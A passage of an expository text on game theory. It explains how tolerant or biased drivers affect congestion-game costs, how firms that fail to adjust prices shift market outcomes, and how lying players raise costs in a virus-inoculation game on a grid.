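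When everyone travels from the same start to the same finish on such a network, the total cost can fall by at most about hε for small ε. *Path Deviations Outperform Approximate Stability in Heterogeneous Congestion Games* (Kleer and Schäfer, 2017) had already shown that it can rise by at most ε. On the ten-stage chain, a tolerance of 0.1% therefore lowers the total cost by at most about 1%, compared with 3% on the most favourable general network.

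The limit on increases has a short proof. In any traffic pattern, wherever a series-parallel network divides, at least one branch that carried traffic at equilibrium carries no more than it did at equilibrium. Following such branches from start to finish gives a route on which no road is busier than at equilibrium, so this route takes no longer than the equilibrium journey. Tolerant drivers take at most 1 + ε times as long as the quickest route, and hence at most 1 + ε times the equilibrium time.

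Networks with crossing links do not always contain such a route. One of Cheng and Jiang's examples has nine entry roads from the start and nine exit roads to the finish. With traffic x, the i-th entry road takes time ix and the i-th exit road takes (10 − i)x. Each entry road connects to the exit road of the same number by a link that takes no time. Each of the first eight entry roads also connects to the next exit road by a link that always takes 0.1. Two more links that always take 0.1 run from the start to the first exit road and from the ninth entry road to the finish.

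At equilibrium, a tenth of the traffic takes each of the ten routes that include a constant link, and every journey takes 1. If a ninth of the traffic instead takes each of the nine routes that use the free links, every entry and exit road becomes a ninth busier and journeys take 10/9. A driver who switched back to a route with a constant link would still meet the extra traffic and would take 1.1. Every driver is therefore within about 1% of the quickest route, but total travel time is 11% higher than at equilibrium. No route has more than three roads, so long routes do not explain the large effect.

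These limits depend on latencies not being too steep. If a latency can be any continuous function that never falls as traffic rises, Cheng and Jiang show that even a tiny tolerance can remove almost the whole cost on some general networks. On a series-parallel network, the total still cannot fall below 1/(1 + hε) of the equilibrium cost. Kleer and Schäfer prove that in a network with n junctions and one start and finish, the total can grow by a factor of at most (1 + ε)/(1 − εn) if ε is below 1/n. This bound holds for latencies of any shape, but it is of little use in a large network, where ε would have to be tiny.

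### Why the limit involves a square root

The proof compares the two traffic patterns at each other's latencies. Let x be the exact equilibrium and z the approximate one, and write C(x | z) for the total time drivers would need if they were routed as in x but every road kept the latency it has under z. Two inequalities describe the drivers' behaviour:

- C(x) ≤ C(z | x), because at the exact equilibrium everyone is already on a quickest route.
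- C(z) ≤ (1 + ε) C(x | z), because under z everyone is within a factor of 1 + ε of the quickest route.

The saving C(x) − C(z) equals T − R, where

T = C(x) − C(x | z) and R = C(z) − C(x | z).

T is the time drivers would save at the new latencies if they kept their old routes. R is the extra time they spend by taking the new routes instead. In the ten-stage chain, the old routes take 9 at the new latencies, so T = 1 and R = 0.1.

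A large saving requires a large T and a small R, but with straight-line latencies a large T forces R up. If a road's latency falls by a fraction q, its traffic must fall by at least a fraction q, and the road contributes q times its original total time to T. By the first inequality, R is at least the sum over all roads of the change in traffic times the change in latency. This road contributes at least q² times its original total time to that sum. Since the average of squares is at least the square of the average, R ≥ T²/C(x).

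The second inequality limits R from above, to ε(C(x) − T). Writing t for T/C(x), the two limits together give

t² ≤ ε(1 − t),

so t can be at most about √ε. The ratio of the new cost to the old is then at least 1 − t + t². The ten-stage chain meets both limits exactly, with t = 0.1 and ε = 1/90.

For latencies of degree d, a road's latency falls by a small fraction q when the road loses only about q/d of its traffic. This reduces the lower limit on R to about t²/d, so t can reach √(dε). On series-parallel networks, the network's structure directly limits t to at most hε/(1 + hε), which is the smaller of the two limits when ε is small.

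For increases, Cheng and Jiang fix the ratio α of the new cost to the old and find the smallest R that any traffic pattern with that ratio could have. With straight-line latencies and α up to 2, it is (α − 1)²/α times the equilibrium cost. The tolerance allows at most εα/(1 + ε) times that cost. Combining the two gives

α ≤ 1/(1 − √(ε/(1 + ε))),

for ε up to 1/3, which is where the 11% comes from.

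### The older bound against the optimum

Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis (2008), in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, compare approximate equilibria with the least possible cost instead. For straight-line latencies and ε up to 1, they show that the cost is at most

4(1 + ε)/(3 − ε)

times the optimum, a bound that Roughgarden had already proved by another method. For larger ε it is (1 + ε)². The proof follows the three steps for Pigou's price of anarchy with one change. Tolerance puts a factor of 1 + ε into the first step, so that C(z) ≤ (1 + ε) C(y | z) for any other routing y. The same square as before then gives C(z) ≤ (1 + ε)(C(y) + C(z)/4), and rearranging gives the bound.

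At ε = 0.01 the older bound is 1.351, and it tends to 4/3 as ε vanishes. It cannot go below 4/3 because an exact equilibrium also counts as an approximate one, and on Pigou's roads the exact equilibrium's total travel time is 4/3 of the optimum. The bound therefore combines the harm from tolerance with the harm from selfish routing. If it were used to compare an approximate equilibrium with an exact one, a tolerance of 1% would allow total travel time to fall by up to 25% or rise by up to 35%. Cheng and Jiang's limits for the same case are 8.6% and 11%. The two methods give the same limit on increases once ε reaches 1/3, and the same limit on decreases once it reaches 1/2.

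Which of the two bounds on the welfare gap is better depends on what an analyst knows about the network. If the analyst knows only the shape of the latencies, 1.351 is the best possible bound at ε = 0.01. If the analyst knows that the ordinary equilibrium is close to optimal, with a ratio below about 1.22, multiplying that ratio by 1.11 gives a tighter bound.

Christodoulou and colleagues also bound the cost of the best approximate equilibrium, which matters to a planner who can choose among equilibria. For ε up to 1, this cost is at most 4/((3 − ε)(1 + ε)) times the optimum. The bound falls from 4/3 at ε = 0 to 1 at ε = 1, since drivers who accept a route that takes twice as long as the quickest will accept the optimum in any such network. It improves slowly, to 1.325 at a tolerance of 1%. The worst case is a pair of roads like Pigou's on which the constant road takes 1 + ε. Drivers then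 won't use the constant road unless the variable road carries all the traffic.

### How many drivers err, and by how much

Now suppose that only a share β of drivers tolerate ε and the others insist on a quickest route. On a series-parallel network with one start and finish, Kleer and Schäfer prove that the cost is at most 1 + βε times the equilibrium cost. With several groups, the bound is 1 plus the average tolerance. The bound 1 + βε cannot be improved, because on two roads with constant times of 1 and 1 + ε, the average time is exactly 1 + βε when all the tolerant drivers take the slower road, compared with 1 at equilibrium.

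On general networks, too, the effect depends on the share of tolerant drivers multiplied by the size of their tolerance. Cheng and Jiang's limits for general networks use the drivers' tolerance only through the inequality C(z) ≤ (1 + ε) C(x | z), which adds up everyone's time. If a share β of the drivers on each journey tolerate ε and the rest tolerate nothing, the inequality holds with βε in place of ε. For small βε, total time can then change by a proportion of at most about √(dβε). If a tenth of the drivers on each journey tolerate 10%, the limits are the same as if everyone tolerated 1%. With straight-line latencies, total time can then fall by at most 8.6% or rise by at most 11%. The same substitution in the older bound gives 4(1 + βε)/(3 − βε) for βε up to 1.

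The same limits also apply to drivers who misjudge travel times. If a driver's estimate for each road is off by a factor of at most 1 + δ in either direction, the route they pick takes at most (1 + δ)² times as long as the quickest. A driver whose estimates are off by up to 1% can therefore be treated as one who accepts a route up to about 2% slower than the quickest.

Kleer and Schäfer show that misjudging drivers can do less harm than tolerant ones when everyone perceives the same distortions but reacts to them more or less strongly. Suppose half the drivers tolerate 10% and half tolerate 20%. On a series-parallel network, total travel time can rise by 15%. If the two halves instead overestimate a route's time by at most 10% and 20%, total travel time can rise by only 10%. A tolerant driver may stay on the worst road they find acceptable, while a driver who misjudges still takes whichever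 road looks best.

### Populations with mixed biases

Meir and Parkes (2016), in *Playing the Wrong Game*, allow for large errors by letting each type of driver minimise its own distorted version of the latencies. They define the biased price of anarchy as the true cost of the worst resulting equilibrium divided by the least possible true cost. One example is the pessimist, who plans as if every road carried α times its actual traffic.

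To measure the size of a bias, they compare the true latency c with the perceived latency ĉ. They look for numbers λ and μ, with μ below 1, such that for all loads x and y

c(x)x + ĉ(x)(y − x) ≤ λ c(y)y + μ c(x)x.

The bias then has size b = λ/(1 − μ). If everyone has the same bias, the biased price of anarchy is at most b. With straight-line latencies, b is 4/3 for unbiased drivers, which is the usual bound. For pessimists, b is 4/(4α − α²) when α is between 1 and 2, and α²/(4α − 4) when α is above 2.

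Mild pessimism is therefore beneficial. At α = 2, drivers act as if traffic were double its actual level, which accounts for exactly the delay they cause others, so b falls to 1. On a Braess network with quadratic latencies, Meir and Parkes find that the ratio falls from 1.63 to 1.02 when drivers overestimate traffic threefold. Stronger pessimism is harmful, and b reaches 2.78 at α = 10.

For mixed populations they prove two bounds. The first uses the average bias and the structure of the network. If all drivers share a start and finish and latencies are straight lines, the biased price of anarchy is at most

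K k Σ βᵢbᵢ,

where βᵢ is the share of drivers with bias bᵢ, K is a constant, and k is the network's serial-parallel width. The width is the largest number of roads that lie together on one route and also belong together to a minimal cut, meaning a set of roads whose closure would separate start from finish, with none of them superfluous. In a network without loops, it is 1 exactly when the network is series-parallel. In the Braess network it is 2, because a driver who takes the shortcut uses the narrow stretch of both ordinary routes.

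The second bound holds on every network but uses only the largest bias. For latencies of degree d it is

(d + 1)Φᵈ⁺¹,

where Φ is the largest factor by which anyone overestimates a latency times the largest factor by which anyone underestimates one. Meir and Parkes also express it through the largest b, in a looser form.

To compare the two bounds, suppose one road always takes time 1 and a variable road takes x/5 when a share x of drivers uses it. The optimum puts everyone on the variable road, and unbiased drivers all choose it, so their average travel time is 0.2. Now let a share β of drivers be pessimists with α = 10, who think the variable road takes 2x. For β up to 1/2, all the pessimists take the constant road, and the average travel time is 1 + 3β + β² times the optimum. For larger β, half the traffic uses each road and the ratio stays at 2.75. The table compares this ratio with the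 two bounds, using constants from the proofs of Meir and Parkes for the average-bias bound.

| Share β of pessimists | True ratio | Average-bias bound | Maximum-bias bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 1.47 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1.31 | 2.68 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 8.07 | 200 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 14.8 | 200 |

Both bounds are loose here, and when everyone is a pessimist the simple bound b = 2.78 is far tighter than either. The average-bias bound rises linearly with β from its value for unbiased drivers, so correcting half the pessimists would halve the bound's excess over that value. A few badly biased drivers can raise this bound as much as many mildly biased ones. The maximum-bias bound jumps to 200 as soon as any positive share of drivers is biased and stays there, so correcting 99% of the pessimists would not lower it.

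Below the limit, the same average error can cause different losses. Consider two roads with constant times of 1 and 1.2. If every driver overestimates the first by 15%, all of them stay on it and no time is lost. If half the drivers overestimate it by 30% and the rest make no error, the average error is the same, but that half moves to the second road and the average time rises to 1.1. If the second road takes 1.1 instead, the shared error causes the larger loss. It sends every driver to the second road, for an average time of 1.1, while the concentrated error sends only half, for an average of 1.05.

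The comparison also depends on whether the bias is a mistake or a real preference. The conference version of *Playing the Wrong Game* (Meir and Parkes, 2018) cites a result by Cole and colleagues that on series-parallel networks, diversity never raises the social cost above that of a uniform population with the same average. The first pair of roads is a counterexample if social cost includes only true travel times. The result holds there if the 15% or 30% is a real dislike of the first road and counts toward the social cost, which is then 1.15 per driver for the uniform population and 1.1 for the mixed one.

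The width k matters because a driver who crosses several routes can delay the people on all of them. Meir and Parkes prove that drivers of one type never face a higher perceived cost than they would if there were k times as many drivers, all of their type. When k = 1, other people's biases therefore never leave drivers worse off than they would be if everyone shared their own type. When k is at least 2 and latencies are steep, a small share of biased drivers can greatly raise other drivers' costs. In their example, a Braess network has two narrow stretches with latency (2x)ᴹ, and all its other roads have zero latency. Unbiased drivers split evenly between the two ordinary routes, at a cost of 1. If a share β wrongly prefer the shortcut, they add to the traffic on both narrow stretches and raise everyone else's cost to (1 + β)ᴹ, which is about 117 when M = 50 and a tenth of the drivers are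 biased.

The biased drivers' route takes twice as long as the others', so in this example ε = 1 and the average tolerance is just 0.1. Averaging over the whole population gives a total of (1 + β)ᴹ⁺¹, or 129. This equals Cheng and Jiang's upper limit for large tolerances, (1 + ε)ᵈ⁺¹, with βε in place of ε. The damage is so large because the latency is steep. With straight-line latencies, the same average tolerance could raise the total by at most 43%.

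Meir and Parkes end by asking for a bound that depends on the average bias rather than the network. Measuring bias by the extra time it leads drivers to accept gives such a bound, at least when all drivers have the same start and finish. If latencies are straight lines, pessimists with α = 10 never choose a route that takes more than ten times as long as the quickest, so ε is at most 9. When they make up 1% of the drivers, the older bound with βε = 0.09 limits total travel time to 1.50 times the optimum on any network. The average-bias bound is 2.94 on the Braess network and higher on wider networks.

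## Markets in which some firms do not adjust their prices

Firms that fail to adjust their prices can change the total outcome far more than their own small losses suggest. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen explained why in *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?* (1985). A firm that ignores a shock of size ε, such as a change in the money supply, loses an amount of order ε², but the economy can move by an amount of order ε, which is far larger when ε is small.

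### A small loss for the firm and a larger one for everyone

Let π(p) be a firm's profit at price p after the shock, and let p* be the price that maximises it. A Taylor expansion around p* gives

π(p) ≈ π(p*) + π′(p*)(p − p*) + ½π″(p*)(p − p*)².

The middle term is zero because the profit curve is flat at its peak. If the shock moves the best price by cε, a firm that keeps its old price therefore loses about

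½|π″(p*)|c²ε².

If a share β of firms keep their old prices, the average price is off by βcε even before the other firms react. Halving the shock halves this error but quarters each firm's loss from not adjusting. The limits for tolerant drivers follow the same pattern, since a tolerance of order ε² lets total travel time change by order ε.

The effect on welfare depends on where the equilibrium was to begin with. Write P for the average price and P* for its value when every firm adjusts. Then

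W(P) ≈ W(P*) + W′(P*)(P − P*) + ½W″(P*)(P − P*)².

If the equilibrium is already the social optimum, W′(P*) is zero and the welfare loss is also of order ε². Otherwise, the middle term remains and welfare rises or falls by an amount of order ε, depending on whether the average price is above or below P*.

Suppose a monopolist sells a product that costs nothing to make, and buyers value it at amounts spread evenly between 0 and M, where M is the money supply. When M = 1, the profit-maximizing price is 0.5. If M falls by 10%, that price falls to 0.45. A firm that keeps charging 0.5 earns 1.2% less profit in real terms than if it had adjusted. The buyers' surplus, what the product is worth to them minus what they pay, is 21% lower, and total welfare is 7.8% lower. If M falls by only 5%, the firm loses just 0.3% of its profit, but welfare is still 3.6% lower.

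The social loss is large because the monopoly price was already too high. Welfare is highest when every buyer gets the product, and it falls 25% short of that maximum even when the monopolist adjusts its price. If the monopolist doesn't adjust to the 10% fall in M, the gap is 31%. If M had risen by 10% instead, failing to adjust would have lowered the real price and reduced the gap to 21%. In an economy of many such monopolists that don't affect each other, the change in the gap is proportional to β, the share that fail to adjust.

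In a competitive market, firms' errors can change employment and output to first order without changing welfare to first order. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Jones and Stock, 1987) models two firms that take wages and prices as given. One hires until another worker would add less than the wage. The other follows a rule of thumb and hires as many workers as it needs to meet demand. When demand rises, the second firm hires more workers, which raises the real wage and leads the first firm to employ fewer. The first firm's reduction offsets only part of the second firm's hiring, so total employment and output rise by order ε. The rule of thumb costs the second firm only order ε² in profit.

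The welfare loss is also of order ε², because at the starting point an extra hour of work produces just enough to compensate the worker for it. That is no longer true if the second firm pays more than the market wage, perhaps to improve morale. An extra worker then produces more there than at the first firm, and Jones and Stock note that moving workers between the two has a first-order effect.

### When other firms follow or offset the error

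Actions are strategic complements if each player wants to do more when the others do more, and strategic substitutes if each player then wants to do less. When a few sellers compete, prices are often complements, because a firm has more reason to cut its price after its rivals cut theirs. Output is often a substitute, because a firm has less reason to produce when its rivals produce more. Angeletos and Lian describe both kinds of feedback in whole economies, where reactions can amplify a shock when interest rates are already at zero and dampen it when people compete for limited resources.

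In *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985), Haltiwanger and Waldman studied populations that mix sophisticated agents, who forecast correctly, with naive agents, who do not. They asked which group has a disproportionate influence on the outcome. Unlike Akerlof and Yellen, they did not require the naive agents' mistakes to be small. In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989), they found that naive agents have disproportionate influence when actions are complements.

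A linear model shows the size of the effect. Suppose a shock calls for lower prices, and let A be the average price cut. Each optimising firm chooses a cut of k + θA, where θ is positive for complements, negative for substitutes and always below 1. A share β of firms leave their prices alone, so their cut is 0. Then

A = (1 − β)(k + θA), which gives A = (1 − β)k/(1 − θ(1 − β)).

Without errors, the average cut would be k/(1 − θ). The ratio of the two is

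(1 − β)(1 − θ)/(1 − θ(1 − β)),

so the errors remove a fraction β/(1 − θ(1 − β)) of the adjustment.

| Share β that do not adjust | Adjustment lost, θ = 0.8 | θ = 0 | θ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21% | 5% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 20% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 50% | 36% |

With θ = 0, the optimising firms do not respond to the firms that err, so each error has only its direct effect. With θ = 0.8, the optimising firms see that a fifth of their rivals have kept their old prices and make smaller cuts themselves, which gives every other optimising firm a reason to cut less too. With θ = −0.8, they make larger cuts to offset the ones their rivals did not make. *Bounded Rationality and Strategic Complementarity in a Macroeconomic Model* reaches a similar conclusion about government policy, finding that small departures from rational expectations have little effect on their own but can have a large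 one when actions are complements.

To turn the lost adjustment into a welfare gap, call the error-free average cut ε, and suppose the socially best average cut is ε + t. Suppose also that any profit a firm loses by mispricing goes to its rivals, so that total welfare depends only on the average cut. If welfare falls with the square of the distance from the best average, the gap is

(t + s)² = t² + 2ts + s², where s = βε/(1 − θ(1 − β)).

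The t² term is the gap without errors. If t is zero, the errors add only s², which is of order ε². Otherwise they also add 2ts, which is of order ε. The table uses ε = 1 and β = 0.2.

| | Average cut | Gap if the best cut is 1 | Gap if it is 1.5 | Gap if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| θ = 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 1.11 | 0.003 |
| θ = 0 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
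| θ = −0.8 | 0.88 | 0.015 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

The socially optimal price cut might be larger than the equilibrium cut if lower prices leave customers with more to spend on other firms' products. It might be smaller if falling prices make debts harder to repay. In that case, welfare is higher when some firms fail to cut their prices, and strategic complementarity magnifies this benefit just as it would magnify the harm in the first case.

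All of the gap is strategic loss, even when there would be no gap without errors. With θ = 0.8 and a best average cut of 1, the optimising firms could reach the optimum by cutting 1.25 each, but they choose to cut only 0.56. Since s rises with both β and θ, an analyst who knows only upper limits on them can put those limits into the formula for s, and the gap is then at most (|t| + s)².

Erring firms lose less when actions are complements. If a firm's private loss is half the squared distance from its best price cut, an erring firm loses 0.15 when θ = 0.8 and 0.60 when θ = −0.8. Firms therefore have less reason to correct their errors in markets where those errors shift the average price more.

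### Price-setting in the laboratory

In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, Fehr and Tyran (2007) ran a price-setting game with 76 students at the University of Zurich, who played in fixed groups of four for 30 periods. Each period, students chose a whole-number price from 1 to 30 and predicted the average price of the other three in their group. After period 15, Fehr and Tyran announced that they had halved the money supply, and they gave everyone new payoff tables. The halving reduced the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5. Changing a price cost nothing, so students who expected the others to move to the new equilibrium had no reason to delay moving there themselves.

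Prices were complements in ten groups and substitutes in nine. Over most of the range, a student's best price rose one for one with the others' average under complements and fell one for one under substitutes. Both treatments had the same equilibrium, the same payoffs there and the same loss from a given mistake. Fehr and Tyran also made the equilibrium the only efficient outcome, because students in pilot sessions without this feature had tried to collude on high prices. The welfare gap at equilibrium was therefore zero, and any shortfall in payoffs came from play away from it.

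| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average price relative to equilibrium, period 16 | 6.6 above | 1.2 below |
| Average prediction relative to equilibrium, period 16 | 8.0 above | 0.9 above |
| Students choosing exactly the equilibrium price, periods 16 and 17 | 23% | 67% |
| Periods in which average prices differed significantly from equilibrium | 8 | 0 |
| Last period with sizeable payoff losses | 27 | 17 |

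With complements, the first response was less than half of the required price cut. In both conditions the students nearly always picked the best price given their own prediction, but with complements many of them predicted that the others would stay near the old price.

Fehr and Tyran then simulated groups in which some players were adaptive (they expected the last period's average price to continue) and the rest forecast correctly. With three adaptive players and one correct forecaster, prices reached equilibrium in period 18 with substitutes and in period 26 with complements. When all four players were adaptive, prices took until period 27 in both conditions, and with substitutes they swung above and below the equilibrium on the way. Substitutes therefore speed up adjustment only if some players forecast correctly and can offset the others' errors.

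No single mix of players fitted both sets of results. The substitutes data looked like groups with one adaptive player, whereas the complements data looked like groups in which everyone was adaptive from period 17 on. Fehr and Tyran found that 49% of students had rational expectations after the shock with substitutes, against 26% with complements. They argue that this is because adaptive predictions fail much more visibly with substitutes. In one mix with three adaptive players, an adaptive player's prediction would be off by 17 with substitutes and by only 2 with complements. So the share of erring players in a population can vary between markets, and a bound that uses a value of β measured in one market may be wrong for another.

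The experiment does not test Akerlof and Yellen's second-order loss. In their theory, some firms forecast correctly but don't choose the best price, while these students forecast wrongly and chose the best price given their forecasts. Fehr and Tyran also deliberately made mistakes expensive, and they accept that the theory may hold where profits change little near the best price.

Economists disagree about why the students were slow to adjust. Fehr and Tyran identify two causes: anchoring on the old price and money illusion, which means judging a sum of money by its face value rather than by what it can buy. The main payoff tables were in nominal terms, so students had to divide by the price level to find their real payoffs. When other groups received tables in real terms, prices with complements differed significantly from equilibrium for four periods instead of eight, and prices with substitutes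 never differed significantly. In an earlier experiment, *Does Money Illusion Matter?* (2001), Fehr and Tyran found long-lasting inertia after a negative shock but little after a positive one.

Petersen and Winn (2014), in *Does Money Illusion Matter? Comment*, built on the 2001 design and found no evidence that people prefer high nominal payoffs to high real ones. They attributed most of the inertia to the difficulty of the task, which people simplify by choosing high nominal payoffs from among the best real ones. Fehr and Tyran (2014) replied that money illusion works through expectations and is evident in both data sets. The size of the error matters more for the welfare gap than its cause, but the cause affects the remedy. Clearer payoff information would help with both money illusion and task difficulty, but less with anchoring.

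*The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018) raises a different objection, directly about the contrast between complements and substitutes. It argues that certain entries in the payoff tables stood out and drew students towards them differently in the two conditions. Changing these entries reduced the difference in initial price adjustment by 59%. If the same proportion applied to the difference of 7.8 that Fehr and Tyran found in period 16, about 3.2 would remain. The direction of the result is unchanged, but the original figures probably overstate its size.

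### Cancellation, learning, entry and arbitrage

In the linear model, the errors of firms that cut prices too much and those that cut too little cancel out if the erring firms' average cut equals the error-free one. But Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Rational Expectations in the Aggregate*, find that expectations that are right only on average typically lead to a systematically different equilibrium from expectations that are right for each person. The errors did not cancel in Fehr and Tyran's complements groups, because three quarters of the students priced above the equilibrium in the first two periods after the shock.

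People also learn, and even with complements the students reached the new equilibrium after about twelve periods. Fehr and Tyran expect that repeating the same shock would gradually shrink the errors, but they are much less confident about a series of different shocks, which is what real firms face. Higher stakes may not eliminate the errors either. Fehr and Tyran cite a review by Camerer and Hogarth that found no replicated study in which higher incentives alone had eliminated violations of rationality.

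A firm's errors may also give it little feedback to learn from. Jones and Stock extend their model to repeated shocks and consider rules of thumb whose average loss is of second order in the typical size of the shocks. One such rule is to pay a constant real wage and hire to meet demand. Firms that follow it lose little on average, but in simulations they produce swings in wages, output and employment that resemble real business cycles.

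Firms that don't adjust their prices could survive for a long time even when competitors can enter. Entrants that price correctly should take business from them, but in the monopoly example, failing to respond to a 10% fall in the money supply costs a firm only 1.2% of its profit. With strategic complements, the entrants also keep their own prices closer to those of the firms that have not adjusted. If entry halves the share of erring firms from 20% to 10% at θ = 0.8, the lost adjustment falls only from 56% to 36%.

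Arbitrage can be far more effective at correcting errors. Traders who see that an asset is too cheap buy it until the price is right, so the optimising players do much more than offset errors one for one. In the linear model, this means θ is strongly negative. At θ = −20, a market falls only about 1% short of full adjustment when a fifth of the players do not adjust. Fehr and Tyran point to laboratory markets for standardised goods in which even computer programs with "zero intelligence" quickly reach the competitive equilibrium.

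Arbitrage requires something that traders can buy cheaply and resell, and enough money to keep doing so. Nobody can profit this way from a restaurant that is slow to change its menu prices. Its rivals can only choose their own prices, and if prices are strategic complements, they profit most by keeping theirs closer to the restaurant's old prices than they would if it had adjusted.

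## Computer owners who falsely claim to be protected against a virus

In *When Selfish Meets Evil*, Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006) studied players who want to do as much damage as possible and who lie about what they are doing. A firm that keeps an old price, by contrast, means no harm, and its rivals can see what it charges. A journal version of their paper, *The Price of Malice*, followed in 2009. The game comes from James Aspnes, Kevin Chang and Aleksandr Yampolskiy, who had analysed it with selfish players only.

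Each of n computers on a grid is linked to the ones above, below, left and right of it. Each owner either buys protection at a cost of 1 or goes without. A virus then starts at a computer chosen at random. If that computer is protected, nothing happens. Otherwise the virus spreads to every unprotected computer it can reach through other unprotected ones, and the owner of each infected computer loses L, which is more than 1.

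### When an owner buys protection

An unprotected computer in a connected cluster of k unprotected computers catches the virus if the virus starts anywhere in the cluster. This happens with probability k/n, so the owner's expected cost is Lk/n. Protection costs 1, so an owner buys it when going without would put them in a cluster of more than n/L computers. At an equilibrium, no cluster has more than n/L computers, and any protected owner who gave up protection would be in a cluster of at least n/L.

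If γ owners are protected and the clusters have sizes k₁, k₂ and so on, the social cost is

C = γ + (L/n) Σ kᵢ².

The sizes are squared because a larger cluster has more members and each of them faces a higher risk. A protected computer that splits a cluster in two therefore lowers the risk for everyone in the cluster, but the computer's owner weighs only their own risk against the price of protection.

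In a grid of 100 rows of 100 computers with L = 100, n is 10,000 and the largest tolerable cluster is 100. If every second row is protected, each remaining row is a cluster of 100 whose members each have an expected cost of exactly 1. A protected owner between two such rows who gave up protection would join them into a cluster of 201 and have an expected cost of 2.01. This arrangement is an equilibrium with a total cost of 10,000. No equilibrium has a higher total cost, because any owner can limit their cost to 1 by buying protection.

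Cooperating owners could do much better. Protecting every fifth row and every fifth column leaves blocks of 16 unprotected computers, for a total cost of 4,624. Diagonal lines of protection lower the total to about 3,700, because the virus moves only along rows and columns.

More generally, dividing the network into square blocks of side a requires protecting a fraction of about 2/a of the computers, and leaves each of the others with an expected cost of a²L/n. The total cost per computer is smallest, at about 3(L/n)^(1/3), when a is the cube root of n/L. Other shapes change only the constant. Since the worst equilibrium costs about 1 per computer, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to (n/L)^(1/3). Dabrowski (2006), in *A Review of The Price of Malice and the Price of Anarchy*, gives the exact limits proved by Moscibroda and colleagues as 1/4 and 6/√π times this cube root. In the example,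 these limits are 1.2 and 15.7, and the diagonal plan shows that the true price of anarchy is at least 2.7.

### Liars whom nobody suspects

Now let b of the owners be malicious and the other s = n − b selfish. A malicious owner claims to be protected but isn't. Moscibroda and colleagues count only the selfish owners' costs, since malicious owners could otherwise raise the total just by harming themselves. They define two ratios:

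- The price of Byzantine anarchy, PoB(b), is the cost of the worst equilibrium with b malicious owners divided by the least possible cost.
- The price of malice is PoM(b) = PoB(b)/PoB(0), which measures how much the malicious owners add to the harm that selfishness already does.

An equilibrium here means that no selfish owner could lower the cost they expect, given what they know. That cost can differ from the one they actually face. When selfish owners don't know that anyone is lying, they choose as if every claim of protection were true.

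In the row equilibrium, four liars, one in each of four successive protected rows, can join five clusters of 100 into one of 504. Each member's expected cost rises from 1 to 5.04, but none of them knows it, so none buys protection. The four liars, out of 10,000 owners, raise the selfish owners' total cost by 20%, to 12,016.

With b liars placed in this way, the joined cluster has (b + 1)n/L + b members, and the total is

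n + b(b + 1)n/L + b².

Dividing by n gives a price of malice of about 1 + b²/L for this grid. It grows with the square of b because each further liar adds more victims and also raises the risk for all the earlier ones. The general result of Moscibroda and colleagues is that for b < L/2 − 1 the price of malice is of order

1 + b²/L + b³/(sL),

meaning that it stays between two constant multiples of this expression. The last two terms add up to b²n/(sL), so the third matters only if liars are a large part of the population. For larger b, the price of malice is of order L.

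It cannot grow faster because a liar's computer has four neighbours and so connects at most four clusters. This means b liars can connect at most 3b + 1 clusters, each with at most n/L members. A cluster's total cost rises with the square of its size, so liars do the most harm when they are all in a single cluster, which then has a total cost of order b²n/L. Everyone else has a cost of at most 1 each. Schmid (2007), in *On the Impact of Malicious Players in Distributed Systems*, uses the alternating rows (turned into columns) to show that liars can do this much damage.

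The limit at L/2 − 1 also comes from the rows. If each row has n/L computers, there are L rows. Half of them are unprotected, so L/2 − 1 liars are enough to connect all the unprotected rows. In the example, 49 liars create a cluster of just over half the network and raise the total from 10,000 to 257,401.

The number of liars matters far more here than their share β. With L = 100, 49 liars can connect all the unprotected rows whether the grid has ten thousand computers or a million. Total cost rises about 25-fold in both cases, though the liars make up 0.49% of the owners in the first and 0.0049% in the second. For tolerant drivers, a small enough share guaranteed a small effect, but a bound for this game that used only β would have to allow a loss of order L for any positive share.

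Nearly all the harm depends on the victims not knowing who is lying. If everyone knew, no selfish owner would have a cost above 1 at an equilibrium, because they would buy protection instead. The total with four liars would then be at most 9,996, slightly less than the worst case without them. A planner who knew where the four were could also place the lines of protection around them at little extra cost. The loss from errors is therefore close to zero, and the gap of about 8,300 comes almost entirely from the selfish owners' choices, some of which are based on false information.

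### Owners who know about the liars and fear the worst

Moscibroda and colleagues next assume that selfish owners know how many liars there are but not who they are. These owners are extremely risk-averse and judge each option by the cost they would face if the liars were in the worst places for them.

With four liars, an owner in an unprotected row of 100 fears being part of a cluster of 504. Some owners in each such row therefore buy protection, until four liars could not join the remaining clusters into one larger than 100. In one equilibrium, every twentieth computer in those rows is also protected, which leaves clusters of 19. Four liars can connect five of these into a cluster of 5 × 19 + 4 = 99. A typical protected owner who gave up protection would risk being in a cluster of 119, so they keep it.

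Even if the liars behave in the most harmful way possible, this outcome costs only about 6,225. The 250 additional protected computers cut the expected cost of infections from 5,000 to less than 1,000. The table compares the two cases on the same grid, using the equilibria with alternating protected rows.

| Liars | Total cost if nobody suspects them | Total cost if owners fear the worst |
|---|---|---|
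| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10,201 | 7,549 |
| 4 | 12,016 | 6,225 |
| 9 | 19,081 | 5,977 |
| 19 | 48,361 | 6,217 |
| 49 | 257,401 | 7,525 |
| 100 | 259,900 | 9,900 |

In the last column, the cost falls at first, then rises as owners buy more protection than the danger justifies. Once there are n/L liars (100 here), an unprotected owner could always end up in a cluster of more than 100, so every selfish owner buys protection.

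The liars contribute nothing to the improvement. If owners wrongly believed there were nine liars, the total would be 5,905, a little lower than with nine real ones. Schmid notes that belief in malicious players may be enough to produce the improvement, and suggests that network designers might use the threat of malice to get more cooperation.

### How much fear can help

Moscibroda and colleagues call 1/PoM(b) the fear factor. It exceeds 1 when the presence of malicious players lowers the selfish players' total cost. They prove that for b < n/(2L) the price of malice is at least

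(√π/48)(1 + bL/(2s)),

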